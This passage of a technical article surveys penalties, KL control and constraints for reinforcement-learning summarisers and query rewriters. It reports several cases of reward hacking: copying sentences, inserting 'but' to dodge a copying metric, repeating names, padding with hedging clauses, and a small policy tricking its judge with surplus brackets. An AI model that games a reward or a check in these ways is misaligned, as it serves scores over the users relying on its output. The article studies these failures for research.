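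After the collapse, only the KL penalty still had an effect, and the optimiser moved the policy closer to the starting model without restoring useful summaries. Mukherjee suggests several precautions, including a lower token limit, a stronger KL penalty and a judge model that penalises incoherent text. The judge's penalty would have had to take effect early, because it too would have cancelled out if eight strings of digits had all received the same low score.

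Reasoning models with a strict length limit have this problem on a larger scale. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gave zero reward to any answer that exceeded the limit. At the start of training, all 16 sampled answers earned zero for nearly half of the questions, mostly because all 16 were too long, so the model learned nothing from those questions.

Liu and colleagues changed the training algorithm rather than the penalty. They discarded questions on which all the answers earned the same reward and loosened the limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability. They also divided each answer's difference from its group mean by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps tiny differences within a group from becoming large advantages. With these changes, the plain cut-off shortened answers by more than 70 per cent without reducing accuracy, and they concluded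 that the training algorithm matters more than the design of the penalty.

That conclusion is based on tasks with checkable answers. Discarding uniform groups also can't help a summariser that breaks a rule in every sample, because no groups would be left to train on.

### When a good summary counts as a bad one

A penalty for looping text should be large enough to push a summary below the group average, however good the rest of it is. A length penalty usually should not do this to a good summary of ordinary length. In the group of four, the deduction from A therefore has to be more than 0.23 for repetition and less than 0.23 for moderate length.

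*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a length penalty can discourage correct answers in reasoning models. Suppose a model gives six answers, three correct and three wrong. Without a length penalty, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. The correct answers are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long, and an existing formula that penalises long correct answers gives them rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The wrong answers get 0. The longest correct answer's reward is below the group mean of about 0.26, so its advantage drops to −0.17 and training makes that answer less likely.

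The wrong answers fare worse, at about −0.85, and the penalty is partly meant to discourage the longest of three correct answers. But it does harm when the model can solve a problem only at length, because it then discourages the only approach that works. DRPO avoids this by comparing the lengths of correct answers only with one another. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, it shortened answers to school mathematics problems by 77 per cent and lost 1.1 per cent in performance, while the next-best method shortened them by 68 per cent and lost 4.3 per cent. Summaries don't divide into correct and incorrect ones, so a developer applying DRPO to summarisation would first have to choose a quality score above which a summary counts as good.

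Li, Lou and colleagues keep the continuous score and multiply it by a length factor instead:

reward = R / (1 + α × length / group mean length).

With α at the chosen value of 0.33, a text of average length keeps 75 per cent of its quality score and one of twice the average keeps 60 per cent. Because the penalty is multiplied by the quality score, a text that scores zero for quality earns nothing however short it is, whereas with a subtracted penalty it can still gain by being short. The Catalan text simplifier also used multiplication.

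They set α by a rule that a developer could also apply to summaries. A response of average length with the highest quality in its group must not have a negative advantage. They tested different values of α in a short trial at the start of training and chose the largest that met this condition consistently, for instance at least 99.9 per cent of the time. With α at 1, responses became much shorter but improved little over the starting model. Values below the chosen one brought no consistent gain.

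They also tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter chat model trained on a reward model's scores. Ordinary GRPO raised the chat model's score on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 77.2 to 90.6 and doubled the average response length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the length factor, the score rose to 92.8 and responses averaged 1,178 tokens. Subtracted length penalties damaged performance at every weight they tried, but this doesn't hold in general, because the agent-history summariser of Zhang and colleagues improved with a subtracted penalty when its weight was small.

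### Choosing the weight by what it costs

A developer could also decide in advance how much quality to give up for brevity. Developers usually can't measure that loss well, but LinkedIn could because its summaries are used by another model. Behdin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Large Language Models Serving Systems for Semantic Job Search*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to shorten job descriptions. A smaller model uses the shortened description to estimate whether a job matches a search. The quality part of the reward is the negative KL divergence between the smaller model's yes-or-no probabilities given the summary and those given the full description. Leaving out text that does not affect the match estimate therefore does not lower this part of the reward.

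The team tried two length penalties, where r is the summary's length divided by the original's and w is the weight:

P₁ = −w × [(r − 1/3) / (2/3)]² if r is above 1/3 and the original has at least 256 tokens, and otherwise 0;

P₂ = −w × r².

The first has no further effect once a summary is down to a third of the original's length, while the second always favours a shorter one. The results below include Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and GSPO, which applies GRPO's update limits to whole texts instead of single tokens. Ranking quality means NDCG@10, a measure of how well a system orders its top ten results.

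| Training | Penalty | Weight | Reduction in length | Loss in ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt to summarise | None | – | 52% | 2.5% |
| GRPO | P₁ | 0 | 52% | 1.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₁ | 0 | 66% | 1.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₁ | 0.1 | 84% | 1.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₁ | 1 | 92% | 2.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₁ | 10 | 94% | 2.4% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₂ | 0.1 | 89% | 2.0% |
| Dr. GRPO | P₂ | 10 | 98% | 3.9% |
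| GSPO | P₂ | 0.4 | 93% | 2.0% |

The runs with a penalty weight of zero provide a kind of control that most work on guard-rails lacks. In these runs, Dr. GRPO still shortened the descriptions by two thirds, presumably because much of a job advertisement is irrelevant to the match. The penalty accounts for the remaining reduction.

P₁ gives no reward for going below a third of the original length, yet with a weight of 10 the summaries shrank to about 6 per cent of the original. Behdin and colleagues call this margin-seeking. Sampled summaries vary in length, so under a heavy penalty the policy learns to stay far below the limit, which can make a generous limit much stricter in practice. At the highest weights the summaries also became terse and note-like.

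The team had decided to accept a loss of up to 2 per cent in ranking quality, so they chose GSPO with P₂ and a weight of 0.4. This shortened the descriptions by 93 per cent, both at the median and for the longest ones. Dr. GRPO with P₁ and a weight of 1 did almost as well, shortening them by 92 per cent for the same loss, so the shape of the penalty made little difference here. Quality nearly always fell steeply once the reduction went beyond 93 to 95 per cent, and omitting the descriptions altogether would have lowered it by 9 per cent.

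Readers of summaries don't give a quality score like NDCG@10. A developer can still follow the procedure by first deciding how much quality loss to accept and then trying a range of penalty weights, but the chosen weight will be only as reliable as the measure of quality.

### Penalties that add up

Several moderate penalties can be excessive when combined. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, trained a half-billion-parameter model to write social-media posts about news articles. Posts that resembled successful earlier ones earned high rewards, and rewards typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8.

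In Krishnan and Evans's first run, the eight posts sampled for each article became identical after about 100 steps, each giving just the title and a link. They suggest that the model had learned to treat a zero gradient as safe. A simpler reading is that nothing rewarded the zero gradient, and training could no longer change the posts once they were all alike. Krishnan and Evans then added a penalty for similarity among the eight posts. Such a penalty can help while some posts still differ, but eight identical posts would all receive the same penalty, so it would cancel out.

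The model then began to repeat phrases within a post, which led to further penalties. An original post now risked several deductions at once, and the model started echoing familiar text, including its own prompt. In an invented example of this incentive, a lively post that scores 0.6 but has an even chance of losing 0.85 earns 0.175 on average, less than a dull post that reliably earns 0.2.

The published totals do not agree with one another. The list of penalties reads:

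- 0.2 to 0.3 for echoing the prompt;
- 0.1 for lack of diversity;
- 0.15 to 0.2 for repetition;
- 0.2 for suspicious patterns;
- 0.2 for an empty response.

The listed penalties add up to between 0.85 and 1.0, but Krishnan and Evans give the total as "up to" 0.85 and say this amount overwhelmed the reward. They then report fixing the problem by cutting the maximum total from 2.8 to 0.85, so 0.85 appears as both the harmful total and the corrected one. The list may show the values after the fix, since that cut is 70 per cent and they say they reduced the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent.

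They advise that stacked penalties should not exceed half of a typical positive reward. Even for a reward of 0.8, the limit would be 0.4, which the repaired system still exceeds. They also reworded the prompt to stop the echoing, so it is impossible to tell how much the smaller penalties contributed. The case is a plausible warning about adding penalties one by one, but it doesn't establish a reliable limit.

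### Constraints instead of weights

Constrained optimisation lets a developer state how much of a fault is acceptable and leaves the weight to the training program. The problem is to

maximise E[r(y)] subject to E[c_i(y)] ≤ α_i for every i,

where E is the average over the summaries the policy writes, r is the reward, c_i is a cost that measures the i-th fault, and α_i is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The usual approach gives each constraint an adjustable weight λ_i, called a Lagrange multiplier, and combines everything in one expression:

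L = E[r] − Σ λ_i (E[c_i] − α_i).

Training changes the policy to raise L and the multipliers to lower it. With a step size of η, each multiplier follows

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(c_i − α_i)).

The penalty grows when the rate of repeated phrases is above the developer's limit and shrinks when it is below. If the developer accepts a repeated phrase in 2 per cent of summaries and 10 per cent of a batch have one, the multiplier rises by 0.08η. If the rate then drops to 1 per cent, the multiplier falls by 0.01η.

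*Controllable Summarization with Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Chan, Wang and King, 2021) applied this to two news summarisers, a pointer-generator and DistilGPT2 (a compressed version of GPT-2). The reward was BERTScore, which estimates how close a summary is in meaning to a human-written one. One constraint set the permitted share of repeated three-word sequences to zero. For length, the user picked one of ten ranges, and the cost was how many ranges the summary was off by, divided by ten.

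On CNN/Daily Mail articles, the constraints raised the share of summaries in the requested range from 74 to 94 per cent for the pointer-generator and from 51 to 70 per cent for DistilGPT2. Both models also scored higher on ROUGE. But fixed weights, tuned by hand on a validation set, also brought DistilGPT2 to 70 per cent, with nearly the same ROUGE. The constraints were therefore useful mostly because they avoided hand-tuning two or three weights for each task.

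If the limit α_i is zero, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost c_i can't be negative and so neither can c_i − α_i. In the length experiment, the multipliers kept rising throughout training, even as violations became rarer. The final size of the penalty therefore depends on the step size and the number of updates. A small tolerance, such as 2 per cent, would allow the multiplier to come down again.

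Chan and colleagues also used a different baseline from the Summary Loop's. They subtracted the greedy summary's BERTScore but not its penalties, so a fault that the greedy and sampled summaries share still counts against the sampled one, even though training has no clean summary to favour in that comparison.

Multipliers need extra care with GRPO. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that adding the reward and costs before normalising them makes each constraint's effective weight equal to its multiplier times the spread of its cost, divided by the spread of the total. Adjusting one multiplier changes the spread of the total, and so changes the influence of the reward and every other constraint. They instead normalise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers.

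They tested this on school mathematics problems, with short answers as the reward and correctness as one of the constraints. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the version that added first solved 73 per cent of the problems in an average of 120 tokens, while the version that normalised first solved 89 per cent in 257. LinkedIn's task has the same form, since the team wanted the shortest summaries that lost no more than 2 per cent in ranking quality. They searched for the weight by hand.

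A constraint of this sort limits an average, so individual summaries can still break it. It can also fail outright. In another experiment, Chan and colleagues let the user choose how heavily the summary should reword the article. When the user asked for the highest of three levels on CNN/Daily Mail, only 0.01 per cent of DistilGPT2's summaries met the request before constrained training, and 1.9 per cent did afterwards. Fewer than 5 per cent of the training summaries were at that level, so the policy had few examples to learn from, and a growing multiplier can't supply more.

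A policy can satisfy every constraint and still commit faults that the constraints don't cover. Chan and colleagues twice had to add a constraint during development. In one task, the user named people or places, and a question-answering model tested whether the summary answered questions about them. The summariser began repeating the names within a sentence, which made the question-answering model more likely to pick them as answers. Most names have only one or two words, so the three-word rule missed the repeats, and the team added a constraint on repeated names.

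The second case came from the rewording task. The program measured copying by squaring the length of each copied passage, adding the squares and dividing by the length of the summary. A 20-word summary copied as a single passage scores 400 / 20 = 20. Inserting "but" in the middle splits it into two passages of 10 words and lowers the score to 200 / 21 ≈ 9.5. The summariser often inserted "but", even where there was no contrast. The team added a constraint that banned the word unless the human summary contained it, which would also penalise correct uses of "but" where the human summary lacked the word.

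No constraint covered factual accuracy. When asked for the highest level of rewording on Newsroom articles, the two models complied 99 and 87 per cent of the time. In a check of 100 articles, human raters judged 52 and 66 per cent of those summaries faithful, compared with 98 and 96 per cent at the lowest level, where the models mostly copied. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of paraphrasing, but without ratings of the unconstrained models it is unclear whether the constraints made it worse. Adding a constraint on accuracy would require an automatic measure, such as the entailment classifier of Roit and colleagues, which passed many summaries that human raters rejected.

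## Guard-rails in summarisers trained on human preferences

A reward model trained on people's choices between summaries can in principle cover accuracy, wording and usefulness together, because people can weigh all three when they compare summaries, whereas an entailment classifier tests only whether the document supports a summary. Three linked studies combined such a reward with simple rules about length and form. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers for news articles and for posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues revised the method and used larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 system with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024).

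| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion |
| Starting model | General language model | Trained on human summaries | Trained on human summaries |
| Human judgements | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts | About 65,000 choices between two | The 2020 collection |
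| Rule about form | −1 without a line break between tokens 55 and 75 | Fewer than 48 tokens | −1 without an end token within 53 tokens |
| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | 0.03 on Reddit, 0.1 on news | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last two length limits are nearly the same, because the newer models split text into slightly more tokens.

### Copying whole sentences

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that texts from the starting model had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A summary that broke the line-break rule received a fixed score of −1, the same as an acceptable summary one standard deviation below the starting average. As training raised the scores of other summaries, this fixed score became a heavier penalty.

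Copied sentences can satisfy this rule as easily as new ones. The trained policy copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news. The team called their models "smart copiers" because they often skipped an irrelevant opening. The Reddit policy copied the first three words of 28 per cent of posts overall, but of only 0.2 per cent of posts that began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey". However, the starting model also skipped such openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the reward.

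Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and data set and counted those in which the source supported every statement:

| Training | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human summaries only | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Reward model only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human summaries, then reward model | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

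The policy in the last row copied whole sentences 6 per cent of the time on Reddit and 30 per cent on news. It reworded more but often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. When labellers compared the two policies, they preferred the copying one 80 per cent of the time on Reddit and 74 per cent on news. They also preferred its summaries to the human-written ones in 96 per cent of comparisons on Reddit and 84 per cent on news.

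Ziegler and colleagues offer two readings of these results. One is that copying was the easiest way to be accurate. Labellers were told to mark down information that was not in the source, but were told nothing about copying. The starting model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced copying. On this reading the policy did what the labellers had asked for, and a developer who valued accuracy above new wording might be content with it.

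The other explanation is that hurried labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, which the policy learned to pass. The team favour this explanation for why labellers preferred the policy's summaries to human ones, which the need for accuracy does not obviously explain. Agreement was also low. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed about 60 per cent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 38 or 46 per cent of the time (the paper gives both figures). Guessing would produce 25 per cent agreement. Labellers even preferred the first three sentences of the source to the trained policy's summaries, by 55 to 45 per cent on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

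The 2020 study helps to decide between the two. Its labellers had much more training, yet they too preferred the opening sentences of a news article to the human summary. Stiennon and colleagues examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which the opening sentences were rated much higher. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information missing from the article. News sites had written these summaries as highlights for people who could already see the headline. Labellers therefore often had good reason to prefer the copied text.

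The same defence is weaker for Reddit. The better-trained labellers gave poor ratings to summaries that copied a post's opening, whereas the 2019 labellers had preferred such summaries to human ones in 97 per cent of comparisons. The two studies filtered the human summaries differently, which may explain part of the contrast, but the contrast still suggests that the earlier labellers were using a shortcut.

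Length may also have contributed. The line-break rule made the policy's summaries at least 55 tokens long, and many Reddit authors write shorter summaries of their own posts. Ziegler and colleagues did not adjust the comparisons for length.

### A budget of 48 tokens

Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, and trained their starting model on human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They also gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Labellers agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time.

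Heavy copying did not return. The team measured copying as the share of a summary's word pairs that also appear, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, this share was 49 per cent before reinforcement learning and 46 per cent after it. This is probably partly because the team started from a model trained on human summaries, which had already cut copying sharply in 2019. Better labelling may also have helped, but the team changed both at once, so their effects cannot be separated.

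People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to those written by the Reddit authors 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only on human summaries, and about 70 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

The policies had learned to write close to the upper limit, so some of this advantage came from length. Longer summaries can include more of the post, which labellers rewarded. The reward model favoured length more than people did. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 63 to 66 per cent of the time (the paper and its supplement differ slightly). For edits that made summaries longer, both rates were about 89 per cent. The cap therefore limited how far the policy could exploit this bias,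 but the reward still favoured extra words up to the cap.

To estimate the effect of length, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. In its general form, the model is

log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B),

where s(A) and s(B) are scores for the systems that wrote the summaries and c is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the preference to expect between summaries of equal length.

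Suppose a policy's summaries are a quarter longer than the human ones and win 70 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. If c is 1, length contributes log 1.25, or 0.22. The remaining 0.62 corresponds to a win rate of 65 per cent. (The length ratio and c are invented, but the result is close to the real one.)

After this correction, preference for the trained policies over human summaries fell by about 5 points, leaving the larger policy at about 65 per cent. Length accounted for about a third of that policy's advantage over the model trained only on human summaries. The correction assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect whichever system wrote the summaries. The trained policy also came out ahead in a direct comparison at each length, which supported the result.

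Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward models on pairs in which one text was clearly worse:

| Better text | Worse text | 1.3-billion model prefers the better | 6.7-billion model prefers the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles swapped | 93% | 97% |
| Title of the post | Same title written twice | 85% | 58% |
| Human summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34% | 75% |

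The larger reward model almost always scored a summary lower when it swapped two people, but showed almost no preference between a title and the same title written twice. A repetition rule would catch the doubled title with almost no downside. The smaller model usually scored a summary higher when a stock question was added, even though the posts in this test came from a storytelling forum, where authors do not normally ask for advice. Relationship posts made up more than half of the training data, and many of them end with such a question.

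### Why an unfinished summary scores −1

Huang and colleagues give a technical reason for penalising unfinished text. A reward model of this kind calculates a number at every token, but training adjusts only the number at the end token, so the others are meaningless. In one published example, they range from about −7 to just above 0 before the end token, where the actual reward is 0.65. A summary with no end token therefore has no defined reward, and a program that used the last number instead would train the policy on noise.

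During training the policy always generates 53 tokens, and the program discards everything after the first end token. If there is no end token, the summary gets a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score. This also encourages summaries that fit the token limit. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 system used the same rule, because the summaries from its released model always end properly within 48 tokens.

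A score of −1 for a summary that never ends is a penalty only if finished summaries score higher. The team shifted the reward so that human summaries average 0, but weaker summaries can fall far below that. In two published examples, their largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to finished summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. On that scale, a text that never ended would have scored higher than either. The trained policies did learn to stop, but a developer who copies the rule should first compare −1 with the scores of typical early summaries. A fixed deduction, like the one in the Summary Loop, would not help, because an unfinished summary has no valid score to deduct it from.

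Data preparation is part of teaching a summariser to stop. Programs pad short texts with a filler token to make all the texts in a batch the same length, and many use the end token as the filler. All filler tokens are then excluded from training, including the real end token, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using a separate filler token.

Their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human summaries in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons, with the language model GPT-3.5 as the judge. Trained policies again wrote longer summaries than their starting models, and win rates rose with length, but the policies also did better than the starting models among summaries of similar length. The team also tested rescaling the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. The resulting summaries were shorter and won less often, but the two versions performed about equally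 well among summaries of similar length, so the lower win rate did not show that rescaling had made the policy worse at summarising.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs earned higher total rewards than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time. The policy had begun to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

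Huang and colleagues do not establish why the summaries left out spaces. Doing so may not have helped fit more words into 53 tokens, because common vocabularies store a frequent word and the space before it as a single token. A weak reward model is a simpler explanation. The 1-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger ones, and its training data probably contained hardly any text without spaces. An end-token rule would not catch the fault, because text without spaces can still end with that token.

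### What the KL penalty adds

The KL penalty, unlike a rule about form, can also discourage faults that nobody has listed. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without the penalty to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". It would take many separate rules to catch all such output.

The penalty also lets training continue to favour high-scoring text, but at a price. If training found the best possible policy π* for a reward r and penalty strength β, that policy would satisfy

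π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where ρ is the starting model. With β at 0.05, one extra point of reward makes a summary about 485 million times likelier relative to the alternatives. With β at 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows roughly how much protection the penalty can give. Suppose the starting model produces some fault once in a million summaries. With β at 0.05, the fault will eventually dominate if the reward model overrates it by more than 0.05 × log(1,000,000), or about 0.7 points. With β at 0.1 the threshold is 1.4.

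If a fault is already common in the starting model, the reward model doesn't have to overrate it nearly as much for the policy to learn it. Copying is probably an example, because language models tend to assign high probability to text already in their input. Ziegler and colleagues used a penalty more than three times as strong on news as on Reddit, and the policy copied even more. News articles differ from Reddit posts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the penalty clearly did not prevent copying.

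A programming error in the same project showed that a KL penalty can keep text fluent while its content gets worse. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty holding the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever passage it was continuing.

An alternative to the KL penalty restrains the policy by rewarding entropy, or varied word choices. If this bonus is summed over every token, a longer summary can receive a larger bonus. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which tests the method on Reddit summaries, therefore divides the bonus by length to prevent the policy from exploiting it.

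### How far a policy can safely move

The penalty strength β only indirectly controls how far the policy moves. Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies on the same reward model with different values of β. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the final KL divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19, and a β of 0.07 gave 9.4. At a divergence of 19, a typical summary from the policy is about e¹⁹, or 180 million, times more likely than it was at the start.

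The same β can lead to very different results. The two failed runs by Huang and colleagues also used a β of 0.05, but their divergence reached about 50 and 85. The penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, and their totals were still higher than those of the other runs.

A developer can instead choose a target divergence and let the program adjust β to reach it, though this doesn't establish which target is safe. Ziegler and colleagues used this method for their fiction tasks, where runs that differed only in their random starting point had ended up with quite different divergences. After each batch, the program changed β by up to 2 per cent, raising it if the divergence was above the target and lowering it if the divergence was below.

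Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using progressively weaker penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predictions kept rising while people's ratings fell, and eventually people least liked the summaries that the model scored highest.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" includes in its supplement eight summaries from a policy with a divergence of about 250. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight contain "negatively effecting", a triple question mark and a misspelt version of "thoughtwise". They still convey the rough gist of each post, which may be part of why the reward model scored them highly.

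The Summary Loop's template rule would only just have caught this pattern, because its threshold is half the recent summaries. "Stubbornly" is the second word in five of the eight summaries, but "negatively" appears in all eight and is the twelfth word in only four.

Measuring this rise and fall precisely would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and smaller proxy models learned from 90,000 of those labels. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this imitates real training, in which the reward model is a limited copy of human judgement. During reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

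gold score = d × (a − b log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score peaks when log d = a/b − 1 and is back at its starting value when log d = a/b. If the formula holds that far, the whole gain is gone once the divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Larger proxy models and more training data raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that this earlier work did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data, and that researchers have seldom asked how much divergence a given set of preferences can support. A developer who collects judgements on summaries would need to know this limit to set a KL target in advance.

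Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it. The proxy score at that divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between apparent and actual quality was wider. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and their prompts covered general instructions rather than summaries alone.

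### Moving the reference point

Newer work on Reddit summaries suggests that the path a policy takes during training does matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) kept the KL penalty but replaced its reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so that the penalty applied only to changes since the last replacement. They compared this with a fixed reference, again using a gold reward model as the judge. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

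| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the team tried a range of penalty strengths with a fixed reference, and none matched the moving reference. In theory, a weaker fixed penalty should do just as well, because moving the reference i times leads to the same optimal policy as dividing β by i and keeping the reference fixed.

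Their explanation is that some high rewards lie on narrow peaks, where a small change to the text would sharply lower the score. These peaks often reflect errors in the reward model. If training continues long enough after each reset, the policy tends to settle in a flatter region, where the reward model scores the policy's summaries with fewer errors. Measurements during training fit this account, although the mathematical argument assumes continuous outputs, and text is discrete. The largest Qwen model did not improve. The gold judge is also a neural network, so higher win rates do not prove that readers would prefer the summaries.

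The moving reference would also be a poor substitute for a length rule. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong. A general preference for longer summaries might well create such a region, because adding or removing one word changes the score only slightly.

The same study compares training with and without a KL penalty, though on school mathematics instead of summaries. When a small language model judged the answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 1.9 per cent of test problems if trained without the penalty and 55.5 per cent if trained with it. In a similar run with a smaller policy and no penalty, the policy exploited the judge by adding surplus brackets and formatting tags. When a program checked the answers against the correct ones, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger policy (72.4 per cent with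 it, 72.9 without) and reduced the smaller one's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. The penalty therefore helped when the judge was easy to exploit, as a reward model for summaries can be.

Length needs a separate control even when the KL penalty works. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a study of DPO and similar methods, found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so tightly restricting divergence may make padding worse. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate. Quality still declined with too much optimisation, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

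## How the reward is gamed within the limits

A summary can satisfy every length limit and output rule and still score higher than it deserves. The rules narrow what the policy may write, but training still favours whatever the reward overrates within those limits. Some of the clearest recent cases come from models that write short texts for other programs to use.

### Filling the budget with overvalued text

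*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform. When someone searches just after watching a video, the model uses the query and the video to write a more specific query. The set-up is similar to summarisation because the model writes a short text, a neural network scores it, and a cap limits it to 30 tokens.

The network is the platform's own relevance model, which rates how well a query matches a video on a scale from 0 to 1. For each training example, the team collected videos that users tended to click, videos that they tended to ignore, and five random ones. If S is the rewrite's average relevance to each group, the reward is

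r = (S_clicked^1.1 / S_ignored) × (S_clicked / S_random)^0.05.

The policy learned to add hedging clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. The relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with a video, and the clicked videos usually covered a wider range of meanings than the ignored ones. The added clauses therefore raised S_clicked and left S_ignored almost unchanged. By the formula, a 5 per cent rise in S_clicked alone raises the reward by nearly 6 per cent. The clauses fitted under the cap, so the cap did not discourage them. A summariser rewarded for key words has a similar incentive to fill any spare room with a list of topics.

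In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, Cao and Xie (2026) had to deal with copying instead. They trained a summariser to help a second model work through long mathematics problems. Each time the working reaches 4,096 tokens, a program replaces all but the last 128 tokens with a summary of at most 512, and the second model continues from there. To score a summary, the program takes eight continuations that the second model wrote when given the full working, and measures how much less likely that model is to produce them when given the summary instead.

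When averaged equally over all the tokens, this reward strongly favoured copying the end of the working, presumably because the next few lines depend mostly on the last few. Such a copy fits within the length limit but can leave out earlier results that the model will need later.

Cao and Xie changed the reward instead of banning copies. They gave each token in a continuation the weight

w = max(0, log p(token | full working) − log p(token | copied ending)).

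A token has no weight if the copied ending predicts it as well as the full working does. If its probability is 0.8 given the full working but only 0.1 given the copied ending, its weight is log 8, or about 2.1. The reward therefore depends mostly on tokens that are harder to predict without the earlier part of the working.

### How a cut-off hides excess length

The query rewriter also exploited the cap. The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens, because live search used only those. A rewrite cut off mid-clause could therefore score as well as one that ended properly. The share of rewrites that hit the cap rose sharply while every reward measure was still improving.

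Wen and colleagues repaired both faults by multiplying the reward by two factors:

min(25 / L, 1)^0.05 × 0.98^cut.

L is the length in tokens, and "cut" is 1 if the rewrite reached the cap without an end token and 0 otherwise. The first factor slightly penalises hedging even below the cap. The second penalises the cut-off, which the relevance score could not detect. An unfinished rewrite of 30 tokens loses only 0.9 per cent for its length and 2 per cent for the cut-off.

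Such small penalties can work because training compares the two best and two worst of 30 rewrites for each query. When many of the rewrites are about equally relevant, a 3 per cent difference can determine which reach the top two. To measure the penalty's effect, the team trained the model with and without it on the same week of data and tested both versions on the following week.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
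|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off at the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Relevance to clicked videos / relevance to random videos | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

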